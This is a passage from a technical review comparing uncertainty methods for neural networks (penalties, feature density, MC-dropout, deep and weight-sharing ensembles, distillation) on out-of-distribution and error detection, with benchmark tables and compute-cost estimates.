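The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. Their method combines residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, with spectral normalisation, which caps how much a layer can stretch distances. If a layer's output changes by at most half as much as its input, adding the input back gives a total change of between 0.5 and 1.5 times the change in the input, so distances cannot collapse to zero. This argument requires a cap below 1, but Mukhoti and colleagues used a cap of 3 in their experiment with handwritten digits, so the benefit was not guaranteed there and had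 to be tested.

### Ambiguous or unfamiliar?

Even without feature collapse, it is hard to tell an ambiguous familiar input from an unfamiliar one by entropy. With ten classes, a network could distinguish them by splitting its probability between cat and dog for the blurred photograph and giving unfamiliar images the uniform output. With two classes, the right output is 0.5 and 0.5 for both kinds of input, so even a network that produced the right outputs would give them the same entropy.

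Standard benchmarks hide this problem because they contain few ambiguous images. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, which adds digits with several plausible labels to MNIST. They trained three kinds of network on it and tested them on pictures of clothing. Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones well, but its values for clothing spanned the whole range and overlapped with those for both kinds of digit.

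*Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, explains why a single network may get the order wrong. Suppose an ensemble gives an ambiguous image and an unfamiliar one the same predictive entropy, but its members disagree more about the unfamiliar one. Predictive entropy is the sum of mutual information, which measures this disagreement, and average member entropy. The unfamiliar image must therefore have lower average member entropy, so at least one member gives the unfamiliar image lower entropy than the ambiguous one. In the extreme case, every member is undecided about the ambiguous image and certain about the unfamiliar one, so any single member wrongly ranks the unfamiliar image as less uncertain.

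The 2021 version concludes that a single network's entropy cannot capture unfamiliarity. The later version weakens this to "might not", which is all the argument supports, because the argument covers only pairs of inputs with similar predictive entropy. This limitation is still a serious problem for explicit regularisation, which relies on the entropy of one network.

### Feature density as a separate score

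Mukhoti and colleagues use two scores from one network, one for each kind of uncertainty:

1. Train a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, using ordinary cross-entropy.
2. Run the training set through it once and collect the features.
3. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with its own mean and covariance, and add these together in proportion to the class frequencies.
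4. For a test input, compute the density of this mixture at its features.

A low density marks the input as unfamiliar, in which case its softmax output should be ignored. If the density is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is clear or ambiguous. Density alone cannot show this, because ambiguous digits are common in Dirty-MNIST and can also have a high density.

The table gives the AUROC for OOD detection, in percent. The networks are Wide-ResNets with ensembles of five, except for ImageNet, which uses ResNet-50s with ensembles of three. ImageNet-O contains images from classes outside ImageNet, chosen because a ResNet-50 assigns them high-confidence predictions.

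| Training data, OOD data | Single network: entropy | Ensemble: entropy | Ensemble: mutual information | Single network: feature density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 94.4 | 97.7 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 88.4 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 77.4 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 81.5 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
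| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 51.4 | 60.3 | 62.4 | 71.3 |

Feature density beats the single network's entropy in every row. It roughly matches the ensemble in four rows and clearly beats it in two. On ImageNet-O, the single network's entropy does little better than guessing, which is unsurprising given how that dataset's images were chosen.

Part of the gain comes from spectral normalisation rather than from measuring density. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD set, spectral normalisation alone raised the AUROC of ordinary entropy from 77.4% to 85.4%. Density without spectral normalisation reached 87.5%, the same as the full method. But on Tiny-ImageNet, removing spectral normalisation lowered the density score to 78.1%, below that of ordinary entropy. Architecture also matters. On ImageNet, density with a VGG-16, which has no residual connections, scored 54.3%, below both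 ensemble scores.

Which density works best also depends on the OOD data. Mukhoti and colleagues tried giving all classes the same covariance, as earlier work had done. This worked better than separate covariances on SVHN but worse on every other set, so a comparison on SVHN alone would favour the version that is worse for most purposes.

Unlike softmax confidence, feature density should also help detect inputs that have been scaled up far beyond the training data. As an input is scaled up, the features of a ReLU network, like its logits, eventually change linearly. Unless the features become constant, they move away from every class mean, so the Gaussian density falls towards zero while softmax confidence rises towards 1.

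### When mutual information helps

An ensemble can also separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, because its members agree that an ambiguous digit is ambiguous but may disagree about an item of clothing. Mutual information measures only the disagreement. But in the table above, it beats the ensemble's predictive entropy in just two of the six rows. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that if a dataset contains few ambiguous inputs, nearly all high predictive entropy comes from unfamiliar ones, so removing the part due to ambiguity gains nothing. Removing it can even make the results worse, because individual members are often less certain about unfamiliar images, and mutual information does not include that uncertainty.

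Its advantage appears when ambiguous inputs are common. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which a network repeatedly chooses the unlabelled examples it most needs an expert to label. Ambiguous examples are a poor choice because their labels teach it little. With a pool of clean MNIST digits, the number of labels needed for 90% accuracy was:

| Score used to choose digits | Labels needed |
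|---|---|
| Single network: entropy | 245 |
| Ensemble of three: predictive entropy | 185 |
| Single network: feature density | 160 |
| Ensemble of three: mutual information | 155 |

The next pool contained 60,000 ambiguous digits and only 1,000 clean ones. A single network never exceeded about 50% accuracy when digits were selected for labelling by entropy, but it reached 70% after 240 labels when they were selected by feature density. The ensemble's mutual information also worked well, while its predictive entropy fell further behind feature density as labelling continued.

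A single penalised network has no mutual information to use. Joo and Chung suggest that a more expressive last layer might overcome this. Feature density is another option, since it needs only one network. But the density would then detect unfamiliar inputs, and the penalty would no longer have to push predictive entropy on them towards the maximum.

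## Which method do other experiments favour?

Deep ensembles did best in most experiments from 2025 and 2026, both at detecting OOD inputs and at detecting errors, whereas MC-dropout scored above the ensemble on both tasks in Joo and Chung's comparison. In other experiments, MC-dropout improved on a vanilla network in some tests, did worse in others, and beat ensembles in a few tests on brain signals and other time series. There is much less evidence on explicit regularisation, because the main recent benchmarks did not include penalised networks.

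### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Zamyatin and colleagues compared the methods on the standard pairing of CIFAR-10 with SVHN digits. Lafage and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks. Besides their vision transformer on ImageNet, they tested a UNet, which labels every pixel of an image, on the MUAD dataset. MUAD contains synthetic street scenes with 15 known and six unknown classes. They also tested BERT on SST-2, where it classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

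In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify four-second windows of electrical recordings from mice as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. These data differ greatly from the usual benchmarks. The OOD recordings came from narcoleptic mice, other laboratories and rats. To detect them, Sørensen and colleagues averaged predictive entropy over each 24-hour recording.

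The table gives the AUROC (%) for OOD detection, with 95% intervals where available. A dash means the experiment did not include the method.

| Study | Data and network | OOD inputs | Vanilla | MC-dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zamyatin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SVHN | 89.3 ± 2.4 | 88.4 ± 0.9 | 92.4 ± 1.1 |
| Lafage and colleagues | ImageNet, vision transformer | Similar images | 78.0 | – | 78.8 |
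| Lafage and colleagues | ImageNet, vision transformer | Clearly different images | 90.8 | – | 92.1 |
| Lafage and colleagues | MUAD, UNet | Unknown objects | 81.3 | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| Lafage and colleagues | SST-2, BERT | Other texts | 70.2 | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| Sørensen and colleagues | Mouse sleep, U-Sleep | Other cohorts | 72 ± 6 | – | 81 ± 3 |
| Sørensen and colleagues | Mouse sleep, CNN-GRU | Other cohorts | 75 ± 4 | – | 81 ± 2 |

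The ensemble leads in every row, but its margin ranges from less than one point to nine. MC-dropout beats the vanilla network in two of its three rows. On the street scenes, MC-dropout's rank also depends on the threshold. At a 95% true-positive rate, its false-positive rate is 49.3%, slightly lower than the ensemble's 51.4% and clearly lower than the vanilla network's 57.2%.

The ensemble's lead was smallest with the vision transformer, which had trained on 13 million images before its final training on ImageNet. That lead depended partly on leaving the ensemble uncalibrated. Averaging three transformers raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.2% but cannot raise mean confidence, so the ensemble was probably underconfident. Temperature scaling improved its calibration but reduced its AUROC on similar images from 78.76% to 77.99%, almost the same as the vanilla network's 77.96%. On clearly different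 images, the ensemble's AUROC fell from 92.05% to 91.18%.

The sleep study shows that a system can score better on OOD detection and still give worse probabilities. Two older sleep-scoring systems, Somnotate and Spindle, had AUROCs of 86% and 88%, higher than either ensemble. But their NLLs on the unfamiliar recordings were 0.86 and 0.68, roughly two to three times the ensembles' 0.30 and 0.35.

### Equal accuracy, unequal entropy

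In Zamyatin and colleagues' experiment, MC-dropout and the ensemble had nearly equal accuracy on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so we can compare their uncertainty without a large difference in accuracy distorting the comparison.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE (%) | Mean entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 55.8 | 2.55 | 32.3 | 0.327 |
| MC-dropout | 57.8 | 2.05 | 25.1 | 0.449 |
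| Deep ensemble | 57.5 | 1.68 | 20.6 | 0.593 |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7 | 2.36 | 30.8 | 0.400 |

The ensemble has higher entropy than MC-dropout, and better NLL and ECE. Whatever the number of classes, a prediction with confidence c has an entropy of at least 1.39 × (1 − c) nats. If mean confidence matched accuracy, mean entropy would therefore be at least 1.39 times the error rate, which is about 0.59 nats for both methods. MC-dropout's mean entropy of 0.449 nats is well below that, so it must have been overconfident on average. The ensemble's 0.593 nats just reaches the minimum, but its ECE of 20.6% means that it was still far from calibrated.

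MC-dropout and the ensemble both raised entropy on SVHN digits and on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but only the ensemble separated the two sets better than the vanilla network did. At a 95% true-positive rate, the ensemble's false-positive rate was 19.9%, compared with 31.8% for the vanilla network and 32.4% for MC-dropout.

BatchEnsemble is a kind of ensemble that saves memory and compute by having its members share most of their weights. All members use the same weight matrix in each layer, but each member has two short vectors that rescale the matrix's rows and columns. Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble behaved much like a single network. Its AUROC on SVHN was 88.8%, and the mutual information between its members was 0.010 nats, compared with 0.277 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller test on MNIST digits, its four members almost always predicted the same class, and their weights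 were nearly identical.

Zamyatin and colleagues prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weights available to separate networks. The MNIST test is better evidence than this proof that BatchEnsemble's members agree, because even a small set of weights can contain very different functions. Zamyatin and colleagues also point out that BatchEnsemble's inventors, who reported stronger results, used larger networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs instead of 75.

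Wang and colleagues also found BatchEnsemble more useful. In their test with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, mutual information from BatchEnsemble had an AUROC of 78.9%, slightly above the deep ensemble's 78.2%. Different training may explain this, but the two findings need not conflict, because even tiny disagreements between ensemble members can give a high AUROC if they are consistently larger on unfamiliar inputs.

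### Detecting errors

For error detection, the studies report the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is roughly the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage. Wang and colleagues report accuracy instead of error, so the table shows 100% minus their figures. All values are percentages, and lower is better. The ± values are 95% intervals for the sleep study and the spread between ten runs for Wang and colleagues.

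| Study | Test | Score | Vanilla | MC-dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lafage and colleagues | ImageNet, vision transformer | Confidence | 5.0 | – | 4.4 |
| Lafage and colleagues | MUAD, UNet | Confidence | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| Sørensen and colleagues | Unfamiliar sleep cohorts, U-Sleep | Entropy | 5.4 ± 1.5 | – | 2.7 ± 0.5 |
| Sørensen and colleagues | Unfamiliar sleep cohorts, CNN-GRU | Entropy | 5.5 ± 1.7 | – | 3.6 ± 0.6 |
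| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Mutual information | – | 2.1 ± 0.4 | 1.7 ± 0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Six types of ship, ResNet-34 | Mutual information | – | 0.9 ± 0.6 | 0.4 ± 0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Tissue scans, new scanners, ResNet-34 | Mutual information | – | 4.9 ± 3.9 | 4.3 ± 0.4 |

The ensemble again has the lowest value in every row. On the tissue scans, its lead over MC-dropout is too small to mean much, given the variation between dropout runs. Variational inference, which trains a single network with a probability distribution over each weight, did better than the ensemble in that test, with a value of 3.4%.

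A lower area can come from making fewer errors or from ranking them better. Lafage and colleagues also report the error rate among the most confident 80% of predictions, so the two effects can be roughly separated. On ImageNet, 41% of the vanilla network's errors were among those predictions, compared with 38% of the ensemble's. The ensemble therefore ranked its errors slightly better, but a little over half of its gain came from making fewer of them. On the street scenes, the shares were 15% for the vanilla UNet, 19% for MC-dropout and 13% for the ensemble.

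MC-dropout thus made errors in the street scenes harder to detect but unknown objects easier to detect. A benchmark with only one of these tasks would have given a misleading picture of the method.

On the unfamiliar sleep recordings, the ensemble halved the area for U-Sleep and cut it by a third for CNN-GRU. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, left it unchanged for both networks. A penalty that only shrank the logits by a common factor would therefore not have produced the ensemble's gain either.

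The sleep study also includes two kinds of difficult input that averaging did little to detect. The first is signal artefacts, such as bursts of electrical noise, which human scorers had flagged in some cohorts. The vanilla U-Sleep network detected these with an AUROC of 44%, worse than guessing, because it tended to be more certain about windows with artefacts than about clean ones. The ensemble reached only 51%. The second is windows on which two human scorers disagreed about the sleep stage. The AUROC was 76% for the vanilla network and 77% for the ensemble. Averaging should help little here if the networks agree that a window is ambiguous.

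### Where MC-dropout did better

In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) found that MC-dropout was the best of seven OOD detection methods. Their networks use electrical signals from the scalp to predict which movement a person is imagining, such as moving the left hand or the feet. For each person, they left one movement out of training and tested whether the network was more uncertain about it than about the others. They measured uncertainty with the entropy of the averaged prediction, as in most tests of MC-dropout.

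The other methods included a deep ensemble, the confidence of a single network and the feature density that worked well for Mukhoti and colleagues on images. Many of these were ineffective. Scalp signals are so noisy that even familiar movements are hard to classify, so for many people the networks were more uncertain about familiar movements than about the one left out. MC-dropout ranked first, but every method struggled with the task. Mulder and colleagues recommend both MC-dropout and deep ensembles for this use, which suggests that they did not consider the difference decisive.

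The left-out movement is also a harder test than SVHN digits, because it comes from the same person and electrodes as the training data and only its class is new.

Lafage and colleagues' time-series tests also favour MC-dropout. They trained InceptionTime, a convolutional network, on several small datasets and measured the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. On six of the datasets, the results were:

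| Dataset | Vanilla (%) | MC-dropout (%) | Deep ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adiac | 34.4 | 53.5 | 41.3 |
| Beef | 70.8 | 63.9 | 81.9 |
| CricketY | 83.1 | 85.6 | 80.2 |
| CricketZ | 56.5 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| InlineSkate | 83.4 | 76.6 | 87.0 |
| Lightning7 | 87.4 | 80.3 | 92.4 |

MC-dropout was best on four of the six, and the ensemble did worse than the vanilla network on four. These results deserve less weight than the others because the datasets are small and most of the rates are so high that no method is much use. The same benchmark also reports 100% accuracy for MC-dropout on Adiac, which is almost certainly a mistake, since no other method exceeds 79%.

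### How much do the score and the set-up matter?

Wang and colleagues computed several uncertainty scores from the same sets of predictions, which separates the effect of the score from that of the method. They compared mutual information with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein measure is the sum of the distances from the members' predictions to the single probability vector closest to all of them. Like mutual information, it is zero when all members agree.

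The table gives the AUROC for OOD detection in percent, with ten passes for MC-dropout and five networks for the ensemble.

| Training data, OOD inputs | MC-dropout: mutual information | Ensemble: mutual information | MC-dropout: Wasserstein | Ensemble: Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 72.92 | 78.18 | 79.44 | 83.26 |
| CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing | 83.66 | 88.52 | 85.08 | 89.07 |
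| Ships, ships from other datasets | 83.15 | 91.53 | 85.45 | 92.35 |
| Ships, corrupted pictures of ships | 76.29 | 88.15 | 80.71 | 89.90 |

The ensemble beats MC-dropout whenever both methods use the same score. But on SVHN, MC-dropout with the Wasserstein measure beats the ensemble with mutual information, so a study that used a different score for each method could reverse the ranking. Wang and colleagues did not include predictive entropy or a vanilla network, so their results do not show whether either disagreement score beats these simpler alternatives.

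The rest of the set-up matters even more. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD set, an ensemble's AUROC was 78.2% for Wang and colleagues, 92.4% for Zamyatin and colleagues and 97.2% for Mukhoti and colleagues (the ensemble described in the previous section). Wang and Mukhoti's groups both used mutual information as the uncertainty score, and Wang and Zamyatin's groups both used ResNet-18 networks. Wang and colleagues enlarged the images from 32 to 224 pixels across, which may partly explain the differences. Results vary more between studies than between methods within a study, so comparing one group's ensemble with another group's penalised network would not show which method is better.

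MC-dropout is especially sensitive to such choices. A standard ResNet has no dropout, so experimenters have to decide where to put it and at what rate. Masks placed only after the feature layer cannot distinguish two images with the same features, while masks throughout the network can reduce accuracy. Dropout lowered pixel accuracy on the street scenes from 93.6% to 92.6%. Convolutional networks for scalp signals often include dropout already, which may be one reason MC-dropout did well there.

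Tuning can also favour one method. Mulder and colleagues tuned their settings on one person and used them for everyone. Sørensen and colleagues chose the strength of their weight prior, which acts like weight decay, based on how single networks performed, then kept it for the ensemble. That choice should favour the vanilla network, if anything, so the ensemble's lead in their study is unlikely to come from better tuning.

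### Earlier benchmarks

The ensemble's good record goes back to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia and colleagues. According to Sørensen and colleagues, that study found that accuracy and uncertainty estimates both got worse as the data shifted further from the training set, and that ensembles were generally among the most robust methods. Ensembles of ordinary classifiers were also among the best methods on UIMNET, an ImageNet-scale benchmark that Belghazi and Lopez-Paz presented in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* (2021).

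In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2023), Jaeger and colleagues found that plain softmax confidence was the best overall score for detecting a classifier's failures, ahead of specialised methods.

Newer tests extend this work to pretrained transformers and to natural shifts in the data, such as a new laboratory or scanner, instead of synthetic noise. The ensemble still has an advantage in most of these tests, but it is modest for the vision transformer, where the vanilla network was already well calibrated.

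### Could one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as a single member, so comparing the two may be unfair. Abe and colleagues, in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), argue that a single larger network can reproduce the ensemble's benefits for uncertainty and robustness. They also argue that the ensemble does well on shifted data because it does well on ordinary test data, and that disagreement between its members contributes little to OOD detection.

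Mulder and colleagues' results fit part of this argument. The better their networks classified the familiar movements, the better they detected the unfamiliar one. This is only a correlation, though, and clearer brain signals from some people would probably improve both classification and detection.

The sleep study is a more direct check because one of its single networks matched the ensemble on ordinary data. Sørensen and colleagues trained that network with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from different points in one training run.

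| Network and method | NLL, ordinary recordings | NLL, unfamiliar cohorts | Area under risk-coverage curve, unfamiliar cohorts (%) | AUROC, OOD detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, weight averaging | 0.141 | 0.435 | 4.9 | 80 |
| U-Sleep, deep ensemble | 0.142 | 0.299 | 2.7 | 81 |
| CNN-GRU, weight averaging | 0.135 | 0.396 | 6.4 | 84 |
| CNN-GRU, deep ensemble | 0.141 | 0.347 | 3.6 | 81 |

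The single network's NLL was as good as the ensemble's or slightly better on ordinary recordings, but it was worse on the unfamiliar cohorts, where abstaining was also much less effective at avoiding the network's errors. The single network detected OOD recordings about as well as the ensemble, which agrees with Abe and colleagues. This evidence is indirect, because the single network was better trained rather than larger, and its results on the unfamiliar cohorts varied a lot between training runs.

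Zamyatin and colleagues accept that larger networks can narrow the gap, but they cite earlier work to argue that size and ensembling bring different advantages when the total number of weights is fixed. None of the benchmarks in the tables above compares an ensemble with a single network of the same total size, so the objection remains unresolved for current architectures.

### Fine-tuned language models

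The evidence on language models is limited. Lafage and colleagues' BERT experiment is the only recent language-model experiment among these benchmarks, and it did not use a full deep ensemble. To save computation, they built their ensemble by fine-tuning one BERT network and training three classifiers on top of it from different random seeds.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | AUROC, OOD detection (%) | False-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (%) |
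|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 92.55 | 0.27 | 70.16 | 70.62 |
| MC-dropout | 92.55 | 0.31 | 72.23 | 67.36 |
| Three classifiers on one BERT | 93.00 | 0.24 | 74.81 | 62.69 |

MC-dropout improved OOD detection but worsened the NLL on ordinary reviews, while the three classifiers improved both. Their gain in accuracy is about four of the 872 test sentences, so it may be due to chance. The gain in AUROC is more interesting, because classifiers that share all their features should disagree less than separate networks do.

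Some of the OOD texts express opinions about things other than films. These texts still have a correct label, and a classifier that recognises praise for a film may well recognise praise for a restaurant. With only two classes, entropy also cannot distinguish a mixed review from a text that expresses no opinion.

Kong and colleagues' 2020 experiments on BERT compared penalties with MC-dropout but did not include an ensemble. Their results can't be combined with those of Lafage and colleagues to rank all three methods, because Kong and colleagues used NBAUCC, which rewards low confidence in itself, while Lafage and colleagues used AUROC. More recently, Huang and colleagues tested label smoothing on Llama 3 to improve calibration. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a penalty, MC-dropout and a deep ensemble on the same fine-tuned language model.

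### Penalties against ensembles

There also appears to be no recent benchmark that compares label smoothing, mixup or a logit penalty with an ensemble and gives every method the same tuning. Most direct comparisons come from researchers proposing one of the methods, as with RegMixup, error-driven training and Joo and Chung's penalties.

Label smoothing and ensembles can be compared indirectly because each has been tested against ordinary cross-entropy training on ImageNet. Smoothing made errors harder to rank in Xia and colleagues' experiments, while Lafage and colleagues' ensemble ranked them slightly better than a vanilla network did. An ensemble is therefore the safer choice for selective classification. L1 and PER cannot be compared with ensembles in this way because their effect on the ranking of errors has not yet been measured.

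## What does each method cost, and do cheaper or combined versions work as well?

A network trained with a penalty needs about as much compute as an ordinary network. MC-dropout multiplies the compute needed for every prediction, and a deep ensemble multiplies the compute for training and prediction as well as the storage. Versions of the ensemble that save memory or prediction time lose much of its advantage. Penalties and averaging can work together, but both lower confidence, so the combination tends to be underconfident unless we fit a temperature to the averaged prediction.

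### Training, prediction and memory

The table gives the resources each method uses as multiples of what one vanilla network uses. Memory here means the space the weights take up.

| Method | Training | Prediction | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MC-dropout, T passes | 1 | T | 1 |
| Deep ensemble, M networks | M | M | M |

Joo and Chung found no notable difference in running time between their penalised networks and the vanilla one. They used 100 passes for MC-dropout and five networks for the ensemble, so MC-dropout needed 20 times as much computation at test time, although it needed less to train.

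The passes don't depend on one another, so running them in parallel can reduce waiting time, though not total computation. Five networks on five processors can return a prediction almost as fast as one. MC-dropout can put 100 copies of an image into a single batch, each with its own mask, but this takes more memory for intermediate results. Running passes in parallel helps only if the hardware has spare capacity. A server that already runs full batches will process about a hundredth as many queries per hour if each query needs 100 passes.

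### Tuning and held-out data

The table leaves out the search for good settings. Joo and Chung tried four strengths for each penalty, so getting one network took four training runs. They also tried up to five dropout rates. A basic ensemble has no comparable setting to tune, because its members can use the vanilla recipe unchanged. Training a network with a tuned penalty can therefore take nearly as much compute as training an untuned ensemble of five.

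Joo and Chung list the need for held-out data as a drawback of temperature scaling, but they also held out 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR training images to choose the strengths of their penalties.

The held-out set can be much smaller. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* tested different sizes on images, graphs, tables and text, and found that holding out 1 to 5% of the data usually worked best. Too few examples made the fitted temperature unstable, and too many left less data for training. Alternatively, each ensemble member can have a different held-out set that partly overlaps with its neighbours' sets, so that most members can still train on any given example. This helped mainly when the held-out share was large.

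### A worked example

Suppose training one network takes 10 hours, one pass takes 10 milliseconds, and the system answers a million queries one at a time. The tuning column is based on trying four penalty strengths and five dropout rates.

| Method | Training without tuning | Training with tuning | Answering all queries | Wait per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 10 hours | 40 hours | 2.8 hours | 10 ms |
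| MC-dropout, 100 passes | 10 hours | 50 hours | 278 hours | 1 second |
| Ensemble of five | 50 hours | 50 hours | 13.9 hours | 50 ms |

Including tuning, the total computation is about 43 hours for the penalty, 328 for MC-dropout and 64 for the ensemble. The penalty therefore needs a third less computation than the ensemble, a much smaller saving than for prediction alone, where it needs a fifth as much. With 100 million queries, most of the computation is prediction, which takes 278 hours for the penalised network and 1,389 for the ensemble.

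### How many passes are enough?

Most of the 100 passes may be unnecessary. Zamyatin and colleagues used four passes and four ensemble members, citing Ovadia and colleagues' finding that returns diminish beyond four passes and five members. With four passes, MC-dropout in the example above would take 11 hours to answer all the queries, slightly less than the ensemble.

Extra passes make the score less random. If a class's probability has a standard deviation of 0.3 between dropout masks, averaging four passes gives a standard error of 0.15, and averaging 100 gives 0.03. The noise left after four passes can change how inputs rank, so using only four may have put MC-dropout at a small disadvantage in Zamyatin and colleagues' comparison.

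*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) reports Brier scores for ensembles of different sizes. The score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, so lower is better. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it was 0.464 for one network, 0.440 for four, 0.435 for eight and 0.432 for fifteen. Four networks gave three quarters of the improvement from fifteen.

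### Dropout in the last layers only

If dropout occurs only near the end of the network, the earlier layers give the same result under every mask and need to run only once. Let s be the share of the computation that comes after the first dropout layer. The cost of T passes, as a multiple of one ordinary pass, is then

1 + s(T − 1)

| Share after the first dropout layer | Cost of 100 passes |
|---|---|
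| 100% | 100 |
| 10% | 10.9 |
| 1% | 1.99 |
| 0.05% | 1.05 |

The bottom row corresponds roughly to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with dropout just before its last layer. That layer accounts for about 2 million of the network's roughly 4 billion multiplications. In the worked example, 100 passes through it would add only about eight minutes to the single network's 2.8 hours. Zamyatin and colleagues instead put dropout inside the blocks of their ResNet, so each pass had to repeat nearly all the computation.

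Last-layer dropout saves computation, but masks applied after the feature layer cannot separate two images that have the same features. None of the benchmarks in the previous section compares last-layer dropout with dropout throughout the network, so it is unclear how much this limitation worsens detection.

### Ensembles that share weights

BatchEnsemble's members share one weight matrix W in each layer. If rᵢ and sᵢ are the two vectors that rescale it for member i, the weight in row a and column b of that member's own matrix is

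(rᵢ)ₐ × W_ab × (sᵢ)_b

Instead of building this matrix, the network multiplies the layer's input by sᵢ, entry by entry, applies W, and multiplies the result by rᵢ. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000 numbers for it, while four separate networks need 4 million.

BatchEnsemble saves memory but not computation, because each member still multiplies its own version of the input by the shared weight matrix W. All members can do this in one batch, which reduces running time on suitable hardware. Zamyatin and colleagues measured the costs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with four members or passes, and included evaluation in the times.

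| Method | Weights (millions) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 11.17 | 15 minutes |
| MC-dropout | 11.17 | 18 minutes |
| BatchEnsemble | 11.22 | 61 minutes |
| Deep ensemble | 44.71 | 75 minutes |

BatchEnsemble cut the ensemble's memory by three quarters but its training time by less than a fifth. This implementation repeated every training image four times so that each member trained on all the data. The original version splits each batch between the members, which is faster but trains each member on only a quarter of the images at each step.

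BatchEnsemble behaved much like a single network in their tests. They also tried a more flexible version that rescales the weights inside each convolution filter instead of whole channels. This raised the AUROC on SVHN from 88.8% to 91.1%, closer to the deep ensemble's 92.4%, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 93.1%. It also loses most of the memory saving. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights and each member adds six numbers, so four members need 33 numbers, compared with 36 for four separate networks.

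Packed ensembles, which Laurent and colleagues proposed in 2022, make the members smaller instead. They divide a network's channels into groups that don't exchange information, so each group acts as a separate, narrower network. Halving the width of a layer's input and output leaves a quarter of its weights, so four half-width members have about as many weights as one full network. The members run together in a single pass.

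Lafage and colleagues compared packed ensembles with deep ensembles. On street scenes, the packed ensemble had a quarter as many weights.

| Method | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: area under risk-coverage curve | ImageNet: AUROC, similar OOD images | Street scenes: area under risk-coverage curve | Street scenes: AUROC, unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 80.67 | 5.00 | 77.96 | 0.79 | 81.34 |
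| Packed ensemble | 79.23 | 5.48 | 76.38 | 0.77 | 82.56 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.19 | 4.44 | 78.76 | 0.63 | 84.03 |

On the street scenes, the packed ensemble achieved nearly half of the deep ensemble's gain in OOD detection, but only about an eighth of its gain in detecting errors. With the vision transformer on ImageNet, it did worse than a single network in all three columns. Lafage and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's members were too small for the street scenes and suggest making the members wider, which would reduce the saving.

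### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Another approach is to train the full ensemble and then train a single network, the student, to imitate it. In basic distillation, the student learns to match the ensemble's averaged probabilities. Prediction then takes as much compute as it does for one network, but training takes six runs instead of five because the student is trained in addition to the ensemble. With the figures in the worked example, the savings at prediction make up for the extra run after 900,000 queries.

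A student with one output can learn the ensemble's predictive entropy but not its mutual information. Ferianc and Rodrigues (2022), in *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation*, try to preserve this information with a student that has one shared core and several output branches, called heads. They build on an earlier method, Hydra, that pairs each head with one member of the ensemble. Their loss has four parts:

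- Each head should predict the correct label.
- The average of the heads should match the average of the ensemble.
- Each head should match the particular members assigned to it.
- The weights of each head should point in a different direction from the average weights of all heads.

Ferianc and Rodrigues added the last part because matching individual members did not produce diverse heads when they trained the student in a single run. This is probably because separately trained networks agree on most of their training images, which leaves the student little disagreement to copy. An earlier distillation method used additional data to get around this. Ferianc and Rodrigues report better uncertainty estimates without extra data, though they describe the work as in progress. All heads also still see the same features because they share a core.

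### Why calibrated networks make an underconfident ensemble

An ensemble of well-calibrated members is usually not calibrated itself, because averaging their predictions tends to raise accuracy but cannot raise average confidence.

Suppose three networks each choose between two equally likely classes with a confidence of 0.8, are right 80% of the time, and make independent mistakes.

| Votes | Share of inputs | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy |
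|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 0.80 | 98.5% |
| Two against one | 48% | 0.60 | 80% |

Overall, the ensemble is right 89.6% of the time but has an average confidence of 0.70, because averaging the members' probabilities doesn't count their agreement as evidence. Real networks make many of the same mistakes as each other, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is normally smaller.

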